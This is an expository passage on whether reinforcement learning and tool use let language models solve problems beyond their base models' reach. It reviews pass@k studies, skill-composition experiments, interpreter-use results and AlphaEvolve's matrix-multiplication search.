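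A more useful notion is effective support, the set of outputs that a model produces often enough that a developer could find them in a feasible number of samples. Lin and Xu use a similar definition from Wu and colleagues, which includes only outputs with a probability of at least some threshold ε. If a developer can sample a million attempts at a problem, a reasonable threshold is about one in a million.

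It makes more sense to apply the threshold to the total probability of all answers that use the same method than to each answer separately. A typical 1,000-token answer with an average loss of 0.3 per token has a probability of about 1 in 10¹³⁰, even if it uses a method that the model chooses every time. If the threshold applied to individual answers, nearly every long answer would lie outside the effective support, including all those that the model actually writes. Elsewhere in their paper, Lin and Xu do something similar when they group outputs that solve a problem with the same core algorithm.

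Effective support can also change during training. Suppose a hard problem requires five separate steps, and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the problem once in ten billion attempts, which is too rare to find. Suppose the developer first trains it on easier problems that each require one of these steps. With β = 0.2, this raises its success rate on each step from 1% to 60%. If the model carries this over to the hard problem, it will succeed in 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of attempts. A second round of training, on the hard problem and with the penalty measured from the improved model, raises this to about 93%.

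In this example, each round only made some existing outputs more likely, consistent with premise 4, yet a solution that nobody could have found by sampling the base model became the usual one. The result depends on having problems that range gradually from easy to hard, and on skills that transfer between them. If the hard problem requires an idea that isn't rewarded on any easier problem, repeated rounds may never begin to make its solution more likely.

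The theorem also compares the probabilities of complete outputs before and after training without accounting for the parameters that those outputs share in a neural network. Because of this sharing, an adjustment that makes one successful proof more likely can also raise the probability of proofs that the model never sampled but that use the same kind of step. Whether this happens enough in practice to count as a new ability is an empirical question.

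### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Comparing systems that combine human examples and rewards in different proportions gives some idea of what each contributes. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. They first trained a network to predict the moves of strong players in 30 million positions from online games, and it chose the same move as the human 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. Then they had it play against versions of itself and rewarded it for winning. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only on human moves. They also trained another network on self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position.

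However, AlphaGo's developers used the imitating network to propose moves when the system searched ahead during a game, because the full system played better that way. They suggested that people choose a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. In Sutton's terms, human examples were the better source of variation and self-play the better source of evaluation. Sutton cites move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee as an example of discovery, and the system that played it had started by copying people.

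AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, used no human games. It started with the rules of Go and played randomly at first. At each turn, it used its network to explore possible continuations, and this search usually found better moves than the network did alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

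The DeepMind researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better than AlphaGo Zero's network at predicting professional players' moves, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero's network also learned to predict moves by minimising cross-entropy, the same loss that language models use. It could surpass people because the moves it learned to predict came from a search that kept improving. The loss function by itself therefore does not limit a network to human performance.

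Sutton takes AlphaZero, the later version of AlphaGo that also learned chess, as evidence that human knowledge holds systems back. Patel draws the milder conclusion that starting from human games, even if unnecessary, did not stop AlphaGo from becoming superhuman.

A language model can't easily repeat AlphaGo Zero's experiment, because Go has exact rules, a winner in every game and an opponent that improves along with the learner. Formal mathematics comes close, since a proof checker can judge every step. Even there, Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

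The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025. The model's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but it started from a base model that had already learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions and went straight to reinforcement learning. It gave the model problems, told it to write out its reasoning before the answer, and rewarded it for correct answers and for using the requested format. This stage used no human ratings or examples of how to reason.

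During training, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked or reconsidered earlier steps. It also mixed languages and wrote reasoning that was hard to follow, since the rewards did little to encourage readability. To fix this in the main version, DeepSeek-R1, the company added fine-tuning on readable examples, which is a form of imitation.

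| | What people supplied | What it learned from reward |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | The rules and 30 million positions from human games | Stronger play and a way to judge positions |
| AlphaGo Zero | The rules | All of its play |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | The text behind its base model, the problems and their answers | Longer reasoning, more checking and more correct answers |

R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to solve problems much more reliably without copying anyone's solutions to them. It is weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero that a system can do without human knowledge, because its base model had learned to predict text full of people reasoning, checking their work and changing their minds. The base model also already scored 15.6%, so it was producing some correct solutions for the rewards to reinforce.

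## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects existing ones

In theory, rewards can turn a solution that is too rare to find by sampling into a model's usual answer. To test this, researchers give a base model and its reinforcement-trained version many attempts at the same problems. If the trained version solves only problems that the base model also solves with enough attempts, training has selected among existing abilities, which is the claim in premise 4.

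### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

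Suppose a test has 100 problems. A base model solves each of 60 problems in 5% of its attempts and never solves the other 40. The table compares two kinds of training. The first raises the success rate on the 60 problems to 80% and leaves the other 40 at zero. The second also raises the success rate on the 60 to 80%, but brings 20 of the other 40 up to 5%.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3% | 60% |
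| Training that only selects | 48% | 60% |
| Training that also adds abilities | 49% | 80% |

The two kinds of training produce almost the same results with one attempt but very different results with 256. An improvement with one attempt but not with many therefore suggests that training selected existing abilities.

Lucky guesses weaken this inference. Many studies use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing randomly among these 1,000 answers has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries. A model that can rule out some of the answers has a better chance, even without solving the problem.

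Pass@k also doesn't distinguish a very rare solution from an absent one. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, 256 attempts will all fail 77% of the time. When a problem goes from unsolved to solved, training may only have raised the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in ten, which is still selection of an existing ability. Pass@k is best understood as a measure of effective support, meaning the solutions a model is likely to produce in a given number of samples.

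### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

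The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training almost tripled the model's first-attempt accuracy on new problems, but the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell by 5 percentage points. After step 150, the model improved mainly on the problems it was training on.

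The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its base model solved all but one of these.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model's rare successes were lucky guesses by reading its reasoning. The model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 school-level problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and for 5 of the 6 hardest AIME problems it solved, leaving out one ambiguous case. The programming results are better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

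*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When the original model had 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29, and an average of 23.5% of its attempts were correct.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all of the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base models. Part of their evidence is that a base model gave high probability to its trained version's answers, but they tested this on only two problems, with 16 answers to each. The pass@k results support the narrower conclusion that this training made few new problems solvable within a few hundred attempts.

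Reinforcement learning can improve a model a lot even if it only selects abilities the model already has. With six different training algorithms, the trained model's accuracy on its first attempt stayed more than 40 percentage points below the share of problems the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts. Some of that gap comes from lucky guesses, but the rest is ability that the base model has and seldom uses.

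A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given. In this comparison, unlike reinforcement learning, imitation extended the range of problems the model could solve.

### How training can lose solutions

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers an explanation for the drop at large k. Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time. It will probably succeed at least once in 256 attempts, but a training group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from such a group. Meanwhile, rewards on easier problems change parameters that all problems share and make the model's output less varied, so the rare solution may disappear before training ever rewards it.

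Zhou tested a remedy on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training used rewards only on problems the base model had solved at least once in eight attempts. On the others, it penalised the model for moving away from the base model. The figures below are for new competition problems, averaged over three runs for the trained models.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
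| Ordinary training | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Training with the remedy | 29.0% | 73.0% |

According to Zhou, the remedy preserved rare solutions and found almost none to problems that had been out of the base model's reach.

These measurements need independent confirmation. On two tests, at both 1 and 256 attempts, one of Zhou's ordinary training runs has the same scores, to the decimal, as those published by Yue and colleagues, which is very unlikely for a separate run. The paper also counts about 654 lost problems among those with rare solutions but only about 201 among all problems. The arithmetic for groups without a success is sound, but the claim that such groups cause the loss depends on these data.

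Yue and colleagues' results fit the explanation loosely. When they raised the number of attempts per problem in training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, though the base model still scored higher at large k. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, at least one of 32 attempts will be right 28% of the time, compared with 8% for eight attempts. The researchers also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, but this did not restore the lost coverage, so sampling settings alone do not explain the loss.

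### Where in an answer the gain arises

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced the gain to particular tokens. They trained a 4-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with verifiable rewards and no fine-tuning on examples. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, this raised the model's first-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then generated answers using both models together. At each position, they compared the models' most likely next tokens. They sampled from the base model when these matched and inserted the trained model's most likely token when they differed, which happened at about 4% of positions.

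| | Correct at first attempt | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, using the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model with the trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

Borrowing about one token in 25 recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. On an easier set of 500 problems, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models from two families.

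The trained model almost always begins "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", with no other help, recovered 35% of the gain. This part of the gain is close to pure selection, because the base model could evidently already reason better than it usually did.

With the same opening, the later choices added another 5.2 percentage points, or 56% of the gain. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the replacements were changes of wording and other content words. Opening and pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait", together with the prefix "Re", made up under 3%.

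Simple rules could not reproduce the trained model's gain on hard problems. The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, often just before checking a step. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered its accuracy to 4.5%. Karan and Du's procedure, which favours text to which the base model assigns high probability, did not consistently improve accuracy on AIME, although it helped on the easier problems. The gain on hard problems therefore depends on which choices the model makes and where it makes them.

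A small number of changes can require a lot of skill. If a grandmaster overrules a weak chess player twice in 50 moves, the grandmaster supplies only 4% of the moves but may decide the game. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the base model received roughly 250 corrections per answer. These answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own, because each correction influenced all the text after it.

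The experiment also separates the trained model's good choices from its loss of variety.

| pass@256 on AIME | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.6% | 68.3% |
| Trained model | 61.4% | 66.8% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 67.5% | 72.5% |

For the smaller model, the combination beats the trained model by a statistically significant margin, but its lead over the base model could be chance. The trained model on its own had lost its advantage by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, yet its choices were still useful when the base model wrote most of the text. Part of the base model's late recovery may also be luck. It gave 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model, so it had more chances to guess the right number.

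Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that training created reasoning the base model could not produce. Every borrowed token already had some probability in the base model. Because the experiment consults the trained model at every step, it can't show whether the base model would ever make enough of the right choices in one answer without help.

### Problems the base model never solved

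Other researchers report that training with rewards extended what a model could solve. According to *BroRL* (2025), the ProRL project (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that much longer training can do this. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) add that the longer training did so on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, which the base model solved poorly. They object that such evidence often comes from large mixed collections of problems, which makes it hard to see how a model learned something new.

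They therefore built a cleaner test based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for these factories, so no model could have seen it in training. In one family of problems, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

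Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Since all 12,800 attempts failed, its average success rate was probably below about 1 in 4,000. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress because the model never produced a successful attempt to reward.

The researchers then trained the model, at first rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. They then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before rising abruptly, and the final model solved all of the test problems.

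This result is hard to reconcile with premise 4 as a general rule. Nobody showed the model a correct program, and no feasible number of samples from the original model would have solved the test. But the researchers supplied test cases that rewarded partial success, so people did provide information about which programs were closer to correct. The method also failed on a harder family of problems, where no program passed all the tests.

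Practice on easier problems could replace the partial rewards if those problems were closely related to the target task. Training on another kind of pattern matching led to near-complete success on the colour sequences, but training on equally difficult problems about reading colours as binary numbers did not.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a curriculum that changed with its ability. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 attempts per problem to find problems the model could barely solve or not quite solve. They fine-tuned it on a few worked solutions that another model had written for such problems, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty.

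Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models left 538 test problems unsolved in total. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before.

Each round included 20 to 43 worked solutions for the model to imitate, so this is not a test of rewards alone. Cai and colleagues also calculate that a model that fails a problem 256 times could still have a success rate of up to 1.2%, so the starting models may already have been able to solve some of the 226 problems. Some starting scores are also strangely low. Qwen3-8B solved only 23.3% of the 2024 AIME problems and 12.2% of the 2025 ones in 256 attempts, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 68.3% for its base version on four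 years of the same competition. If the test conditions held the starting models back, part of the improvement came from recovering abilities they already had.

### Combining skills and finding new strategies

An ability can be new even if the model already had all of its parts. Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested this in 2025 with functions that transform strings. According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), they first trained models on individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses the same kind of task and reports that reinforcement learning improves performance on chains of different lengths.

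*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports something similar in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 26 as 3 × 7 + 5. The researchers represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The trained models could handle problems with more numbers than any they had trained on, and they produced trees with new shapes. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and still had trouble with some deep, lopsided ones.

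However, models often fail to combine skills they have learned. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark by some of the researchers behind the Manufactoria test, trains models on separate mathematical skills and then tests them on problems that require two of those skills. Accuracy on the individual skills often exceeded 69%, but in almost all cases the models could not combine them. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

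Sun and colleagues got better results with programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained a model on six separate features, such as gravity or a moving box, and then asked for programs that combined two. Success on several such pairs rose from nearly zero to between 60% and 70%. The researchers suggest that combining features in a program mostly means merging pieces of code, while combining mathematical skills may require a new line of reasoning. When a problem needed a different approach, such as recognising a perfectly periodic path, the model's success rate again stayed near zero.

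*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on combined tasks also improves the individual skills involved, but that training on those skills alone may not be enough for the combined tasks.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled which strategies a model knew before it received any rewards. The task was arithmetic with 11 symbols in place of numbers, which a 1.5-billion-parameter model could not solve from memory. In some problems, the model had to find the result of several operations on a starting value. In others, it had to find the starting value from the result. It could work forwards, which suits the first kind, or backwards, which suits the second.

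Models that had seen only the forwards strategy levelled off at about 60% after reinforcement learning on longer problems, and those that had seen only the backwards strategy at about 50%. A model that had seen both reached at least 95%, because it learned which strategy to use for which problem. The one-strategy models never discovered the other strategy, although it would have earned them more reward. Rewards did make existing strategies more reliable over more steps, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues count learning to chain steps together as this kind of improvement. On their view, even Yuan and colleagues' result does not require a new way of reasoning.

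Whether training "adds an ability" depends partly on what counts as one. A model that learns to reliably carry out a nine-step calculation that it used to fail has gained something useful, even if it could already do each step. For premise 4 to limit a model to human text, it would have to rule out both new strategies and new results obtained by combining known steps.

### Three situations a model can be in

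Qu argues that these results conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. Qu asks whether the model ever produces a complete solution in a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each individual step when told which step to take. The answers define three situations:

- **Amplification:** The model sometimes produces complete solutions, and rewards make them more frequent. Most of Yue and colleagues' results fit here.
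- **Composition-limited:** The model can do the steps but almost never puts them together. Rewards can teach the combination if training produces at least a few successes. Yuan and colleagues' experiment is an example.
- **Acquisition-limited:** The model lacks at least one necessary step, so it probably needs examples or other training first. Some of the failures on new strategies may belong here.

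Qu tested this on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each problem required two to four operations in sequence, including both F and G.

Qu trained some copies of each model on F alone and others on both operations, in some cases adding 100 or 300 examples of mixed chains. All copies then went through the same reinforcement learning. The table gives first-attempt accuracy before and after this step.

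| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, plus 300 chains | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 chains | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, plus 300 chains | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

The two Qwen models carried out operations F and G almost perfectly one at a time but never completed a mixed chain, so reinforcement learning had no successes to reward. After 100 examples of chains, the models sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning then helped a great deal.

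Gemma improved without such examples. Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, but none of the 150 test problems. These few successes were apparently enough to start the improvement, and the model then generalised to problems it had never solved. Rewards also raised the share of problems that several copies could solve when given many attempts. Qwen3-1.7B with 100 chains went from solving 18% of the test problems in 64 attempts to solving 48%.

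*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same pattern with chains of four functions drawn from a set of 21. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. After a warm-up on example chains, accuracy was about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as much training in total.

Qu acknowledges a weakness in the framework, which is that testing steps separately can miss a skill the model has. The copies trained on F and 300 chains almost always failed to carry out G by itself, but they used it correctly in some chains. Qu's experiments support the idea that an occasional complete success matters, but they don't show that measuring the steps improves the prediction. Nobody has measured the steps in the Manufactoria experiment, so it is unclear whether that model learned a new skill or combined skills it already had.

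### Model size, training length and the choice of baseline

The largest model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters. Zhou, Sun, Cai, Zhang and their colleagues used models with 3 to 8 billion, and Qu and Krishnamurthy used even smaller ones. There appears to be no public comparison at large k for a leading company's model or for one as large as the K2 Team's, which has 375 billion parameters. R1-Zero's gains on AIME are averages for single attempts, so they could reflect either new abilities or better selection of existing ones. Other researchers could use the intermediate versions that the K2 Team released to run the large-k comparison on a much larger model.

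Most of the experiments were also short, at 150 to 1,000 training steps. In the Manufactoria experiment, success stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch to full rewards, so a team that stopped at step 400 would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, and interprets this as a modest gain in reasoning. But in Yue and colleagues' run, coverage fell further the longer they trained.

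Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, short programs and artificial puzzles, in which the model writes one answer and a program checks it. Yue and colleagues did not let models act repeatedly in an environment and respond to the results, but they suggest that models might find new kinds of reasoning that way.

The base models used for comparison are also changing, because their pre-training data can now include the output of earlier models trained with reinforcement learning. If a new base model solves a hard problem once in 256 attempts, it may have learned the method from an earlier model that found it through reinforcement learning. Comparing the new base model with the version trained further with reinforcement learning would then count the method as an existing ability, even if it never came from human text.

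## What tools add to a language model

The experiments on reinforcement learning mostly tested models that wrote a whole answer without tools. The argument about human text applies to a model with tools only if the tools' results don't help it get beyond that text.

### How a tool call works

The software that runs a model first adds a description of the available tools to the text the model will continue. When the model writes a request in the specified format, such as a short program between two markers, the software pauses the model, runs the program and adds the output to the text. The model then continues from there.

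Lin and Xu give an example from a mathematics competition. A polygon with its corners on a circle of radius a + b has m sides of length a and n sides of length b, where a and b differ. The question is how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, allow such a polygon. The model handled it as follows:

1. It reasoned in words until it had an equation with one unknown, m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π.
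2. It wrote a Python program to test all 10,000 pairs. For each pair, the program checks whether the left side minus π changes sign, which means that a solution lies in between.
3. The software ran the program and inserted its output, 940.
4. The model continued from there and gave 940 as its answer.

The number 940 came from the Python interpreter, so it did not depend on what people tend to write after such a question. If the program had crashed, the software would have added an error message to the text, and the model could have tried to fix the mistake.

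Tools can help a language model in three ways. An interpreter performs exact calculations, such as multiplying two 20-digit numbers, where a model writing out the digits might make a mistake. Calculation only works out what already follows from the information the model has. A search engine or measuring instrument supplies new facts that fill gaps in the training text, including facts from after the text ended. A test suite or proof checker checks the model's own attempt, so the model can abandon a wrong approach early. These checks provide the evaluation that Sutton says ordinary language models lack.

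### Two proofs about tools

Lin and Xu prove that a tool can extend a model's effective support, the outputs it produces often enough to find by sampling. Their first proof uses a function H that assigns a random string of m bits to each input. A model without a tool to look up H(x) has to guess the string, and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If a model with the tool writes a given solution containing H(x) with probability p, the same model without the tool writes it with probability p · 2⁻ᵐ.

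Suppose p is 0.5. With 20 bits, the model without the tool would write the solution about once in 2 million attempts, and with 256 bits about once in 10⁷⁷. The model with the tool succeeds half the time with a single call. Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to search engines, which let a model retrieve an unpredictable passage that it would be unlikely to write by chance.

The second proof is about length. A program that checks every number from 1 to 10 million takes a few dozen tokens. If a model wrote out each check in 10 tokens, it would need 100 million tokens, about 6,000 times the limit in Lin and Xu's experiments. Even with a higher limit, there is some larger set of numbers for which the program fits and the written-out checks don't.

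Both proofs rely on idealised assumptions. Real functions that produce random-looking strings, such as SHA-256, follow published rules, so a model could in principle work through them in text. The second proof assumes that the text has to include every step, but some problems have shortcuts, such as the one-line formula for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10 million. It also counts only tokens, not running time, so a program that would take a century to run can still count as short.

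Neither proof shows that a model will make useful calls. The first assumes that p is not negligible, so the model must already have some tendency to make the right call. Lin and Xu also argue that a tool can't reduce what a model can do, because the model could ignore it and write the same text as before. The old solutions do remain possible, but a real model may write them less often when it has a tool.

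### Experiments with and without an interpreter

Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning on 10,000 math problems to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to use a Python interpreter. They compared the trained model with the ordinary Qwen3-8B, without an interpreter, on two years of the AIME competition and 512 harder problems.

| | pass@1, no tool | pass@1, tool | pass@256, no tool | pass@256, tool |
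|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| 512 harder problems | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

The model with the interpreter stayed ahead even with 256 attempts, unlike most of the trained models in Yue and colleagues' text-only experiments. Of the harder problems, it solved 15.4% that the other model never solved and missed 1.8% that the other model solved.

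The advantage was largest on problems that a standard algorithm can solve. But the model with the interpreter still led by about 9 percentage points at 256 attempts on the problems that another language model rated as least suited to computation. This may be partly because it used code to explore. On one problem, it had to find the largest number with a certain property and guessed √3 from a simple example. It used the interpreter to test other cases, found none that gave a lower value, and then turned to an algebraic argument.

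*E-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models on multi-step tasks in realistic product settings. Being able to run code helped most with retrieving, filtering and totalling data, and less with choosing the right item or threshold.

Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning only on the model with the interpreter, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the training. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, compared four versions of a 7-billion-parameter model: with and without reinforcement learning, each working either in text or with code. Code raised pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. But as k grew, the versions without reinforcement learning caught up with or overtook those with it, in both text and code.

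This suggests that the interpreter made more problems solvable, while training mainly made the model solve them more reliably. That supports a limited form of premise 4, since training selected among things the model could already do with the tool. It doesn't support the idea that human text sets a ceiling, because the tool had already expanded what the model could do. The evidence comes from one small model and 60 AIME problems, on which a model that gives more varied answers is more likely to get some right by luck.

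### Learning when to use a tool

Some models need training before they benefit from a tool. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a Python interpreter to two Qwen3 models that already reasoned well in text. In 400 attempts at hard competition problems, the models made almost no calls to it, yet their accuracy fell. The table shows the results before and after training in tool use.

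| | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, no tool | 54.3% | 66.0% |
| Before training, tool available | 50.3% | 58.0% |
| After training, no tool | 58.5% | 71.0% |
| After training, tool available | 71.3% | 82.5% |

Before training, making a tool available lowered the larger model's score by 8 points. After training, it raised the score by 11.5 points. With the tool, the trained model beat DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a much larger model that scored 76.8% using text alone.

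Cheng and colleagues first trained the models by imitation, fine-tuning them on another model's solutions, which made frequent tool calls with short programs. They chose problems that the other model solved much more often with a tool than without. When every example used code, the smaller model's accuracy without a tool fell to 34.1%, because it kept writing programs, inventing their output and continuing from the invented results. Mixing in text-only examples brought its accuracy back to 49.0%. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and gave no bonus for using the tool.

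One example from the paper shows why it matters when a model runs code. Before training, the larger model counted arrangements and got 75.625, which is impossible because a count must be a whole number. It ran code only once, at the end, and the program repeated the same mistaken assumptions and rounded the result down, so the model answered 75. The trained model ran code at intermediate steps and found the right answer, 88.

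A correct answer after a tool call doesn't prove that the tool helped. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that write code to crop, enlarge or measure images. In one case, a model correctly identified what a glove in a photograph was made of, but its code had only displayed the original photograph again, and a model without tools also answered correctly.

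For comparison, Guo and colleagues told the same models not to use tools, and trained another model to reason only in text. At least one of these tool-free alternatives solved 93.2% of the problems that the first model solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that the second solved. These figures somewhat understate the value of tools, because a problem counted as solvable without tools if either alternative got it right. But a direct comparison is no more favourable to tools. In cases where the first model called a tool, it was right only with tools 9.3% of the time and only without them 9.4% of the time.

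Guo and colleagues studied small models that process images, and they don't conclude that tools are useless. Their results differ from Cheng and colleagues' partly because many of their questions didn't require calculation or information that the model lacked.

### Search loops and AlphaEvolve

A search loop uses verdicts systematically. A language model proposes many candidates, a program tests them, and the best ones become the starting point for new proposals. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe, applies this to computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores the result. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

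1. It picks a program from its database, along with other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background information from the user.
3. A language model writes a change to the program.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The program goes into the database with its score, and better programs are more likely to shape later prompts.

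In Sutton's terms, the model provides variation, the evaluator provides evaluation, and the database retains the successes. Because the model learned about programming and mathematics in training, its changes are much more likely to be useful than random edits. It can propose any number of bad ideas without harming the result, as long as the evaluator recognises them.

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices normally takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method to 4 × 4 matrices twice, first to 2 × 2 blocks and then within them, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. Applied repeatedly to matrices with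 1,024 rows and columns, it takes about 255 million multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's.

The language models, two versions of Gemini 2.0, improved a standard program that searches for such methods numerically, rather than writing down the 48 multiplications themselves. They made 15 successive changes, which included adding random noise to help the search explore and a penalty that pushed values towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator ran each version of the program from several random starting points. It rounded the values to make sure the method was exact, then scored the version on the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number.

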